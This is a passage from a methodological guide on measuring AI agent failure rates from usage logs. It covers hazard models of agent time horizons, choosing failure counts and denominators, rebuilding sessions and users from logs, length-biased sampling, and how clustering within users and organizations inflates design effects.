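| By the end, first failure in each episode only | 76.2% |

The first failure in an episode was much easier to recover from than failures in general. An auditor who used 76.2% as *r* in the formula would be too optimistic about sessions with several failures.

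### Where in a session things go wrong

Errors that decide the outcome tend to come early. Among the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median length was 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

Those positions come from annotators who knew how each run ended. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured them by running the agent again. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks and took failed runs from the tasks it had solved two to six times. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer at various points in each failed run and let the agent continue from there with fresh randomness. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. The decisive step is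 the one where this chance falls most.

Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed trajectories, with about 331 continuations per trajectory. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and 27% of the way through in 60 trajectories from a second, weaker agent. Most decisive steps looked harmless. In 81% of cases, the agent was only reading something, often just as it adopted a wrong diagnosis.

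The median of 28% makes the formula's assumption of equal risk at every step look doubtful for these agents, though it doesn't prove that risk is highest at the start. If risk is constant and a run has an even chance of failing, the median failure comes about 41% of the way through, which is before halfway but well after 28%. Failed runs can also continue long after the decisive step, which makes that step look earlier as a share of the total.

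Many of the 47 trajectories had no single point of failure. In 17 of them, one drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half the loss. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several steps. Even with the full set of continuations, simulations based on the measured curves identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

### The constant-hazard model

A continuous version of the compounding formula has been prominent in debates about how long AI agents can work unaided. METR, a research organization, tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long the tasks take people. It reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

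Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant *hazard*. If an agent has not failed so far, its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of human work is always the same. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}$$

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

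The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's model. A value of 1 means constant hazard, a lower value means hazard falls as the task goes on, and a higher value means it rises. The estimates were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

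But a falling curve can come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, as Ord warned in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half of all sessions have a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 1% risk. At the first step, the average risk is 5.5%. By the twenty-first step, most of the high-risk sessions have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is 2.2%. The average has fallen by more than half, although the risk per step within each session stayed the same.

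Ruiqi Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling curve of the kind Hamilton fitted is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore can't fix this problem.

Repeated runs help show whether hazard changes during a task. Under constant hazard, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as hard as succeeding once at an hour-long task. The hour-long task is easier than the two short runs if hazard falls as a task goes on, and harder if hazard rises. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard.

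The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in the newer release. The hazard rose for nine of ten strong models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with times from human baselines. The test also assumes that an hour-long task behaves like a 30-minute task that continues for another 30 minutes. If longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, the data would look the same as if the hazard were rising.

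The constant-hazard model is a useful baseline, but the evidence doesn't settle which way real agents depart from it. An auditor's log is even less informative about this, because users rarely give an agent the same job twice under the same conditions. If the log records sessions, it is safer to count the failed ones than to estimate their number from the step failure rate.

### Which failed steps to count

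A step failure rate also depends on what the auditor counts as one failure. Here are three invented sessions with the shop agent, counted in different ways:

| Session | Every faulty step | First unrecovered error | At most one failure per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation times out once, then works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancellation times out three times, then works | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent finds the wrong order, cancels it and emails its owner | 3 | 1 | 1 |
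| Total | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Counting every faulty step suits an engineer who wants to know how often the cancellation tool times out, but it overstates the failures in the third session, where one mistake led to two more. Counting at most one failure per session avoids this, but it gives a brief time-out the same weight as the cancellation of a stranger's order. The auditor could instead count only sessions in which the agent failed to do the job.

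The first unrecovered error is closest to the cause of a bad outcome but the hardest to count. The auditor first has to decide when repeated errors count as one event. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts as a single error until the agent recovers, and count a new error if the problem returns afterwards. Under this rule, the three time-outs would be one error.

The auditor must also decide how long the agent has to recover. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in video games, allows ten decisions after the first error. It counted 179 of 565 first errors as recovered, but it classed a case as not recovered if the recording ended too soon to tell, which lowers the recovery rate. In one set of runs in *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, agents corrected an error in 84 runs and later undid the correction in 13 of them. Because a correction may not last, it is better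 to judge recovery at the end of the session where possible.

Finally, someone has to identify the first error, and capable models place it at different steps. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in each trajectory. Labels from two closely related models usually matched, but labels from any other pair matched in at most 21 of 57 trajectories. Only 7 of 188 answers on failed runs identified the measured decisive step. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A model's label may still point to a real flaw, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it marks the cause of the failure.

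If the auditor counts only first errors, the denominator should exclude the steps after them, because those steps can't add to the count. A session with its first error at step 7 of 27 had seven chances to produce it. Dividing by 7 gives a risk of about 14% per step, while dividing by 27 gives under 4%, and the second figure would shrink further if the agent continued for longer. For a whole log, the auditor should divide the total number of first errors by the total number of steps counted this way, including every step of the sessions that had no errors.

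### Dividing by opportunities

Some failures can happen only at certain steps. For example, an agent can't refund the wrong customer while reading a policy document. For such failures, a *per-opportunity rate* divides the number of failures by the number of steps at which the failure could have happened.

Suppose 40,000 of the 800,000 steps in the invented month changed something outside the agent, such as an order or a payment, and 400 of those changes were wrong. The failure rate is 0.05% for all steps but 1% for steps that made changes. If a new version of the agent looks things up twice as often and makes the same changes with the same mistakes, the rate for all steps falls by almost half, while the rate for steps that made changes stays at 1%.

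*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses denominators of this kind. It defines a *consequential action* as a tool call that changes an application's data or has an effect outside the application, such as issuing a refund. Its benchmark has 656 cases, each with a list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts. In 131 of these, the agent should investigate and then take exactly one consequential action.

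For those cases, the study reports two conditional rates. The *premature action rate* is the share of runs in which the agent acted before finishing its investigation, counting only runs in which it tried to act. *Conditional action success* is the share of runs that fully succeeded, counting only those in which the agent finished investigating before it first tried to act. Each run counts at most once in each rate, however many tool calls it contains.

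These rates are useful for locating the problem. The premature action rate ranged from 37.0% to 66.9% across ten combinations of model and harness (the software that runs the model as an agent). In nine of the ten combinations, agents that had the evidence succeeded at least 93.2% of the time. An engineer should therefore work on getting agents to check before they act.

A conditional rate can mislead when it is reported alone, because the agent's behavior affects the denominator. The model GLM-5.2 did about equally well in two harnesses, but for different reasons:

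| | ZCode | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to act, as a share of all runs (derived) | 99% | 63% |
| Acted too early, as a share of runs with an attempt | 66.9% | 46.3% |
| Succeeded, as a share of runs with a first attempt after full investigation | 97.7% | 93.2% |
| Succeeded, as a share of all runs | 32.1% | 31.3% |

Inspect looks much more careful in the second row, but in more than a third of its runs the agent never tried to act, although every case called for an action. The overall success rate in the last row is the product of three shares: the share of runs in which the agent tried to act, the share of those in which it waited, and the share of those in which it then succeeded. An auditor who reports a per-opportunity rate should therefore also report the number of opportunities.

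Failures to act need a different denominator, because they leave no faulty action to count. In another 175 of the benchmark's cases, the right response was to investigate and then do nothing. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs, depending on the combination. Lin and colleagues divide these failures by all runs of such cases, because agents could stop too soon in any run.

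### Why one step can't be judged alone

Whether a step is faulty often depends on earlier steps. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that refunds a duplicate charge. The refund call may name the right charge and amount, and the payment system may accept it. But if the only charge the agent had looked up was a different one for the same amount, it had no grounds for the refund, and someone who saw only the refund call would miss the error.

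Zhao and colleagues describe a longer case in which an agent had to find a code repository and move into its folder before building a website. At step 2, the command to change folders failed without producing any output, which the agent took as success. It then spent steps 7 to 22 writing pages in the wrong place, and none of those steps produced an error message. The agent learned that it was not in a repository only at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

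A reviewer who drew step 15 from that run would see an ordinary page being written. To recognize the fault, the reviewer would need to know what the user had asked for and what had happened at step 2. Zhao and colleagues found that the user's request matters to automated reviewers as well. They had a model read the opening part of each run and judge whether the agent could still recover. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that could not recover when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's main requirements.

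Whether a step was faulty and whether the agent later recovered are separate questions, and it helps to answer them in that order. A reviewer can first read up to the sampled step and decide whether it was faulty given what the agent knew then, and then read the later steps to see whether the agent recovered. Knowing the outcome first may make a reckless action look acceptable or a reasonable one look careless.

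Sampling steps saves less reading than it appears to, because a reviewer may have to read the earlier steps in the session to judge the sampled one. A step drawn at random from a 20-step session has, on average, 9.5 steps before it, so judging 1,000 such steps may require reading about 9,500 others. If the reviewer also has to check whether the agent later recovered, they may have to read the whole session for each sampled step.

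## Building sessions, users and organizations from the logs

To read the session around a sampled step, an auditor has to know which events belong to that session. Some logs include a session ID for every event. In others, the auditor has to infer sessions from timing or content. Users and organizations usually have IDs, but several people can share one, and the same person can have more than one. Mistakes in building any of these units change the measured failure rate.

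### Duplicate and missing steps

Even the number of steps in a log depends on how a step is defined. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It defines a step as one model call plus any resulting tool calls. By that definition, the sessions contain 357,161 steps, compared with 432,510 tool calls. In a log of that size, 4,000 failures would be 1.12 per 100 steps or 0.92 per 100 tool calls.

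Logs can also contain the same step twice. In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one researcher's agents, the software stored overlapping records in several places. The study's rule for removing duplicates compares event IDs where they exist, and otherwise details such as the timestamp, the tool name and the start of the content. The timestamp is important because an agent that retries a failed call produces two nearly identical records, and both are real steps.

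Other steps may be missing from the logs. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) compares coding agents' transcripts with the log of a gateway, a server that forwards requests to model providers. Much of the traffic from developers on subscription plans never reaches the gateway. The two records can also disagree about which model handled a request. In a test of 60 requests, the transcript recorded Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the agent had requested, while the gateway log recorded MiniMax-M2.7, which the gateway's routing rules had selected. An auditor who compared models using only the transcripts would attribute those 60 requests to the wrong model.

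### Sessions from gaps in activity

If a log has no session IDs, the usual method is an inactivity cut-off, which starts a new session whenever a user has been idle for longer than some limit. The most common limit is 30 minutes. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1995 study of web browsing. That study added 1.5 standard deviations to the mean time between events, 9.3 minutes, to get 25.5 minutes, which later researchers rounded up.

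The cut-off can greatly change the session failure rate. Suppose a user has seven bursts of work in a day, separated by gaps of 12, 25, 50, 170, 20 and 40 minutes. The second, fifth and sixth bursts each contain a failure.

| Cut-off | How the bursts group into sessions | Sessions | With a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | each burst separate | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 1–3, 4, 5–6, 7 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
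| 60 minutes | 1–4, 5–7 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The events are the same in every row. Merging two sessions lowers the rate only if both had a failure, so a longer cut-off often raises it. SharpInsight's users typically came back within minutes of a failed session but much later after a successful one, so a 30-minute cut-off would merge many failed sessions with the retries that followed, while leaving most successful sessions separate.

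Researchers disagree about whether there is a natural cut-off between sessions. Halfaker and colleagues plotted the gaps between users' actions on a logarithmic scale and usually found two humps, one around a minute and one around a day. They put the cut-off where a gap is equally likely to belong to either hump, and recommend about an hour as a rule of thumb. But the best cut-off they found was 14 minutes for League of Legends games, 115 minutes for AOL searches and 335 minutes for Stack Overflow questions.

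In *What's in a Session*, Meiss, Duncan and colleagues (2010) found no such dividing line in two months of web browsing by 967 students. As they lengthened the cut-off, the number and length of sessions changed smoothly, so they concluded that any choice of cut-off was arbitrary. The findings may differ because Meiss and colleagues recorded nearly everything each student did on the web, whereas each of Halfaker and colleagues' logs covered a single service that people leave and return to.

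A user can be silent while an agent is still working. Anthropic found that about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The auditor should measure idle time from the last event of any kind, not from the user's last message. Even then, a 30-minute cut-off would split some continuing conversations. In TraceLab, the median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but 10% of waits exceeded 20.6 minutes and 1% exceeded 13.9 hours.

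As a simple precaution, auditors can calculate the session failure rate with several cut-offs. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* does this for the hours an agent was active. It counts at most 30 minutes of any gap as active time, then repeats the calculation with limits of 15, 45, 60 and 90 minutes.

Time alone also can't separate tasks that run at the same time. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a search service. An agent may send several queries at once, so they trained a classifier to judge whether two queries belonged to the same research task. They added each query to the best-matching open session from the same network address. They started a new session if nothing matched well enough or more than 10 minutes had passed.

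This produced 3.97 million sessions. The classifier agreed with a language model's labels on 94% of test pairs. If it recognized true continuations at that rate, independently each time, it would keep a ten-query session whole only 58% of the time. Ning and colleagues also read 100 sessions, set aside four unusually long ones, and found that each of the rest had a single objective. Reading sessions this way can reveal those that mix two tasks, but not tasks that the method has split across two sessions.

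### When the log has session IDs

Session IDs remove most of this guesswork. For example, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service can list a customer's sessions and return all the events in any of them. But a session as logged may not match the unit the auditor has in mind. The median TraceLab session had one turn and lasted about five minutes, while 1% of sessions lasted more than 206 hours. A session that long may contain many unrelated tasks, and a failure in one of them would cause the whole session to be counted as failed.

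A resumed session can include steps from different versions of an agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), resuming a session restores the conversation but uses the software build, settings, models and code repository current at that time. An auditor comparing versions should therefore assign each failure to the version running at the step where it occurred, not the version that started the session.

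*Subagents* are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. If the log gives each subagent its own ID, the auditor may count it as an extra session. Suppose 10 of 100 sessions fail, 48 of the 100 start one subagent each, and 3 of those subagents fail. Counting the subagents separately gives 13 failures in 148 sessions, or 8.8% instead of 10%. The user started only 100 sessions, so the auditor should attach each subagent's steps to the session that started it.

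*Parallel sessions* by the same user should normally count as separate sessions, but they can interfere with each other. The handbook warns against running parallel sessions that edit the same files. If a user does so anyway, one agent may overwrite the other's work, and the failure may appear in the log of the agent that did nothing wrong.

### Accounts, people and organizations

A failure rate per user is usually calculated by counting each account as one person. Suppose 10 people use an agent and 3 of them have a failure, for a true rate of 30%. If they share five accounts in pairs, and the three affected people are in different pairs, 3 of 5 accounts have a failure, or 60%. If each person instead has two accounts, and the three affected people each have failures in only one, the rate is 3 of 20, or 15%.

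Network addresses are a poor substitute for account IDs. Ning and colleagues' 3.97 million sessions came from 558 addresses, or about 7,100 sessions per address. Some of these addresses may belong to servers that send requests for many people. Halfaker and colleagues prefer account IDs, but found that an address combined with browser details seemed good enough for web logs. An agent running on a server may not provide browser details.

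Overlapping sessions on one account can come from several people sharing it or from one person running several agents at once. If the auditor can't tell which, a rate per account, labeled as such, is more accurate than a rate per user.

Users who belong to more than one organization can be counted more than once. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 users in the invented month are consultants who each work for two customers. Adding up the users at each organization would then give 2,100. For a rate per user, the auditor should count each consultant once and combine their sessions, which may require matching two account IDs. For a rate per organization, the auditor should assign each session to the organization whose ID appears on its events, because otherwise a failure during work for one customer could count against the other.

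Open-source projects show the same overlap. SWE-chat has sessions from 707 code repositories but only 589 users, so some users must have worked in more than one repository. Grouping sessions by repository can therefore split one user's sessions across groups, whereas each user in the invented month belongs to a single organization.

### Automated and internal traffic

Automated traffic can make up a large part of a log. The *SkyServer Traffic Report*, which covers five years of visits to a public astronomy database, excludes two automated or administrative clients with 17 million and 42 million page views, together nearly half the total. About 65 million page views remained.

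Unusually regular timing can help an auditor find such traffic. Halfaker and colleagues noticed a spike in gaps of exactly 18 minutes in Wikipedia's mobile logs. They traced it to a few users that were probably automated and removed them from the data. But regular timing is weaker evidence in an agent's log, because a customer may have a good reason to run an agent every hour.

The auditor should therefore ask what the traffic was for. Internal tests don't belong in a rate that describes customers' experience, which is why Ren and Ahn removed an internal account from SharpInsight's log. Scheduled work for a customer should count, though it may need a separate rate because nobody is watching to correct the agent. Scheduled work is also easy to miss. Claude Code's menu for resuming sessions hides any session that began with /loop, a command for repeating a prompt, so an auditor who listed sessions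 from that menu would omit those.

### How Anthropic chose its units

The available IDs limit what an auditor can measure, as Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows. The study used data from the company's public API and Claude Code.

Anthropic's API carries requests from thousands of customers, many of whom build their own agents. Anthropic could not reliably link these requests into sessions, so it drew 998,481 individual tool calls at random. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. Its input included the customer's instructions to the agent and the conversation up to that call, but not the whole session.

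Claude Code is a single product, used mostly for programming, but Anthropic could follow its sessions from beginning to end and link them to users. Its researchers could therefore measure how behavior changed with experience, which they could not have done with the API sample. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

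Anthropic states that its API sample overrepresents deployments that make many tool calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls, but its share of jobs could be much smaller. If each coding job took 50 calls and every other job took 10, coding could make up half the calls with only a sixth of the jobs.

A sample of steps is enough to answer questions about steps. Anthropic found that 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a million similar calls would include about 8,000 that appear irreversible. A step sample can also show which tools fail most and whether their failure rates are changing.

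A sample of unlinked steps can't show how many sessions contained an irreversible action, because that depends on how those actions cluster within sessions. It also can't show how many users had a failure or how often agents recovered.

Even when sessions are linked to people, a sample can include too few sessions from each person to show who had a failure. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over roughly seven months, or about 1.7 sessions per person. Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, so the sample would probably miss many of the people who had a failure.

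### Drawing sessions through their steps

If an auditor samples steps at random and then judges the session each one came from, long sessions will be overrepresented. A session with 100 steps is 20 times as likely to appear in the sample as a session with 5. Because of this *length-biased sampling*, the share of sampled sessions that failed can differ from the share of all sessions that failed.

Suppose a log has these 1,000 sessions:

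| | Short sessions | Long sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Steps per session | 5 | 100 | 14.5 on average |
| Total steps | 4,500 | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| Failed sessions | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 48 (4.8%) |

The true session failure rate is 4.8%. But long sessions contain 69% of the steps, so a randomly drawn step has a 69% chance of leading to one. The share of drawn steps that lead to a failed session is, on average,

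$$\frac{4{,}500 \times 0.02 + 10{,}000 \times 0.30}{14{,}500} = 21.3\%$$

The correction is to give each draw a weight of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps in its session. Let *N* be the number of sessions and *T* the total number of steps. Session *i* has *nᵢ* steps, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it failed and 0 if it did not. A random step falls in session *i* with probability *nᵢ*/*T*. The average weight of a draw, and the average weight counting only draws from failed sessions, are

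$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{n_i} = \frac{N}{T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \frac{n_i}{T}\cdot\frac{y_i}{n_i} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{T}$$

Session length cancels out of both. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of failed sessions over *N*, the session failure rate.

If the auditor draws 1,450 steps, about 450 will come from short sessions, including 9 from failed ones. About 1,000 will come from long sessions, including 300 from failed ones. The weighted rate is

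$$\frac{9/5 + 300/100}{450/5 + 1{,}000/100} = \frac{4.8}{100} = 4.8\%$$

Each long session appears about ten times in this sample. The auditor needs to judge it only once but must count that judgment for every draw. Removing the repeats and then applying the 1/*n* weights would give about 2.4%, because each long session would count only once and still have a small weight.

The auditor must know *n*, the full number of steps in the session, including those after the sampled step. If the session is still running or some of its records are missing, *n* will be too small and the session will get too much weight. *n* must also count the unit being sampled, so if the auditor samples tool calls, *n* is the number of tool calls in the session.

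If *n* is unavailable but the auditor can recognize a session's first step, the auditor can keep only the draws that land on first steps. Every session has exactly one first step, so all sessions have the same chance of selection. This would discard most of the sample, leaving only about 100 of the 1,450 draws, and the auditor would still need the rest of each session to judge it. If a complete list of sessions is available, drawing from it is much simpler.

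Real sessions vary in length even more than those in the example. TraceLab's sessions had a mean of 101 tool calls and a median of 25, and the longest 1% had at least 1,438. These figures imply that the shorter half of the sessions contained at most about 12% of all tool calls, so an unweighted draw of tool calls would include few from those sessions.

The same bias appears when an auditor finds users through their sessions, and weighting each session by one over its user's number of sessions corrects it in the same way.

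### SWE-chat as a sampling frame

SWE-chat, which supplied the command-line sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, is a large collection with known gaps. Its sessions come from public code repositories whose developers chose to install a logging tool from Entire.io. By September 2026, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

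About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If the failure rate there were 10 percentage points higher than elsewhere, the overall rate would be 1.6 points higher than the rate for the other repositories. Such a large cluster also makes estimates less precise.

One repository can have a larger effect on a result that covers only part of the data. Baumann and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and measured how often users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Two topics tied for the highest rate, 74%. One was debugging version-control metadata, and 61% of its prompts came from Entire.io's repository. The topic's high rate may therefore reflect one company's project more than the topic itself.

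The collection also changes as it grows. Between April and September 2026, it went from 205 to 707 repositories, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that survived into developers' commits (saved versions of the code) rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents could explain some of this increase, but so could the different mix of projects and products.

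The most serious gap for a failure audit is that some failed sessions are missing from the data. The tool stores session logs alongside committed code, so if a developer discards everything the agent produced, the log may never reach the public repository. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

They calculated how much it could matter. A language model rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions had been abandoned and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*):

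| Share of all sessions abandoned and missing | Average success score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Missing sessions can have a larger relative effect on a failure rate. Of the recorded sessions, 12.5% scored below 50. If 20% of all sessions were missing and would have scored zero, including them would raise that share to 30%.

A score of zero may be too low, since a developer can learn something useful from a session and still discard the code. But nobody knows how many sessions are missing, so the true average could be below the table's lowest figure. A company auditing its own agent can avoid this problem by recording each session when it starts, whether or not the user keeps the result.

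## How similarity within users and organizations reduces precision

A thousand sessions from 50 users usually give a less precise estimate of an agent's failure rate than a thousand sessions drawn individually, because sessions from the same user tend to have similar outcomes. An auditor needs to know how strong this tendency is and whether it matters for the claim in the audit report.

### Why one user's sessions are alike

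Each person tends to bring an agent the same kind of work. In the invented month, one shop employee might only ask the agent to track parcels while another asks it to resolve disputed refunds, and the second will see more failures week after week. Users also reuse their prompts, so an ambiguous instruction can cause the same failure many times. A developer's sessions often share a codebase, and so the same broken test or missing documentation. An agent without permission to access a database will also fail at every job that needs it.

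Organizations add causes of failure that affect many users at once. An administrator chooses which tools to connect, what the agent may do without approval and what standing instructions it gets. If a company connects the agent to an old order system that often times out, all its employees will have more failures, even those who have never worked on the same task.

### The intraclass correlation for failures

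The *intraclass correlation* (ICC, or ρ) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Suppose each user *i* has a long-run failure rate *pᵢ*, and the average of these rates is *p*. A yes-or-no outcome with an average of *p* has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

If all users have the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If some users always fail and the rest never do, ρ is 1.

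The definition is easier to picture with two sessions from the same user. The chance that the second one fails depends on what happened in the first:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{first failed}) = p + \rho(1-p) \qquad P(\text{fail} \mid \text{first succeeded}) = p(1-\rho)$$

ρ equals a session's chance of failing if another session from the same user failed, minus its chance of failing if that other session succeeded. With a failure rate of 6% and a ρ of 0.2, these chances are 24.8% and 4.8%. In most pairs of sessions from the same user, both still succeed, so a ρ of 0.2 can be hard to notice when reading logs.

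### Estimating it from a pilot

An auditor can estimate ρ from a small first sample with several sessions per user. Suppose the auditor draws 50 users from the invented month, each with exactly 20 sessions, and judges all 1,000 sessions:

| Failed sessions out of 20 | Users | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 60 |

The failure rate is 6%, and 18 of the 50 users had a failure. Some of the differences between users are luck, since even identical users would not all have the same number of failures in 20 sessions. *Analysis of variance* separates luck from real differences by comparing two quantities. With *k* users, *m* sessions per user, an observed failure rate *rᵢ* for each user and an overall rate *r*, they are

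$$MS_B = \frac{m}{k-1}\sum_i (r_i - r)^2 \qquad MS_W = \frac{m}{k(m-1)}\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)$$

The first, the mean square between users, measures how far users' rates lie from the overall rate. The second, the mean square within users, measures how much sessions vary for the same user. If users did not really differ, the two would be about equal. In the pilot they are 0.276 and 0.045. The estimate of ρ is

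$$\hat\rho = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (m-1)MS_W} = \frac{0.276-0.045}{0.276+19\times0.045} \approx 0.20$$

If the first mean square is smaller than the second by chance, the estimate is negative, and auditors usually treat it as zero. If users have different numbers of sessions, auditors weight each user's terms by that user's number of sessions, *mᵢ*, and replace *m* in the last formula with (*n* − Σ*mᵢ*²/*n*)/(*k* − 1), where *n* is the total number of sessions.

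An estimate of ρ from 50 users is rough. In this pilot, two users accounted for a third of all failures, and leaving them out lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0.10. The auditor can be fairly confident that users' failure rates differ but should plan for a range of values of ρ.

### From correlation to design effect

The *design effect* (DEFF) is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Its formula follows from adding up variances. Each session has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), and any two sessions of the same user have covariance ρσ². One user's *m* sessions form *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of that user's number of failures is

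$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the sessions were independent, the variance would be *m*σ². Adding up independent users and dividing by the number of sessions does not change the ratio, so

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

For the pilot, this gives 1 + 19 × 0.203, or about 4.9. Dividing the 1,000 sessions by 4.9 gives the *effective sample size*, about 206. The 50 users' sessions give an estimate of the failure rate about as precise as 206 sessions drawn independently would. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which raises it from 0.75 percentage points to about 1.66. An auditor who ignored the grouping would report an interval of 4.5% to 7.5% rather than about 2.8% to 9.2%. Intervals that ignore the grouping would contain the true rate about 63% of the time, instead of 95%.

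Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated this kind of error with a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some people's writing than on others'. Clustering was mild, with an ICC of about 0.1, and there were only about three texts per person, so the design effect was about 1.2. Ignoring the grouping therefore did little damage, and the resulting intervals still contained the true value about 92% of the time.

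Clusters usually differ in size. If user *i* has *mᵢ* sessions, the same derivation gives

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+\left(\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i}-1\right)\rho$$

The fraction is the average cluster size when each session, rather than each user, counts equally. Suppose 40 of the 50 users had 5 sessions each and the other 10 had 80 each. There would still be 1,000 sessions and a mean of 20 per user, but the fraction would be 65. With a ρ of 0.2, the design effect would be 13.8 instead of 4.8, and the effective sample size would be 72.

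Anglin follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in treating the mean cluster size as a reasonable substitute for the fraction. That works in Anglin's simulations, where people had an average of 30 texts with a standard deviation of 5, because the fraction is then about 31. It fails for the 50 users above, and it can also fail for agent logs, which often have a few very heavy users. Even the formula that uses the fraction assumes that heavy and light users have the same average failure rate. If their rates differ, the auditor should calculate the variance directly from each user's totals.

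### Large clusters

A small ρ can still cause a large loss of precision, because the design effect multiplies it by the cluster size. In the invented month, an average user has 20 sessions and an average organization has 400:

| ρ | DEFF with 20 sessions per cluster | DEFF with 400 sessions per cluster | The most one cluster can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 100 sessions |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 21.0 | 20 sessions |
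| 0.20 | 4.8 | 80.8 | 5 sessions |

With a ρ of 0.01, 400 sessions from the same organization give only about as much precision as 80 independent sessions, even though any two of them would show almost no resemblance.

The last column is 1/ρ, the upper limit that a cluster's effective size, *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), approaches as *m* grows. If ρ is 0.05, judging a user's thousandth session adds practically nothing to the precision of the overall rate, though it may still help explain that user's failures.

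### Users inside organizations

When an auditor draws whole organizations, each session in the sample resembles two groups of others. It has a correlation ρ_u with the same user's other sessions and a smaller correlation ρ_o with the sessions of that user's colleagues. If each organization has *u* users with *s* sessions each, counting the pairs as before gives

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(s-1)\rho_u + s(u-1)\rho_o$$

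Suppose ρ_u is 0.20 and ρ_o is 0.02. In the invented month, *s* and *u* are both 20, so for each session there are 19 others from the same user and 380 from that user's colleagues. The design effect is 1 + 3.8 + 7.6, or 12.4. The correlation between colleagues' sessions is only a tenth of that between the same user's sessions, but colleagues' sessions add twice as much to the design effect because there are 20 times as many of them.

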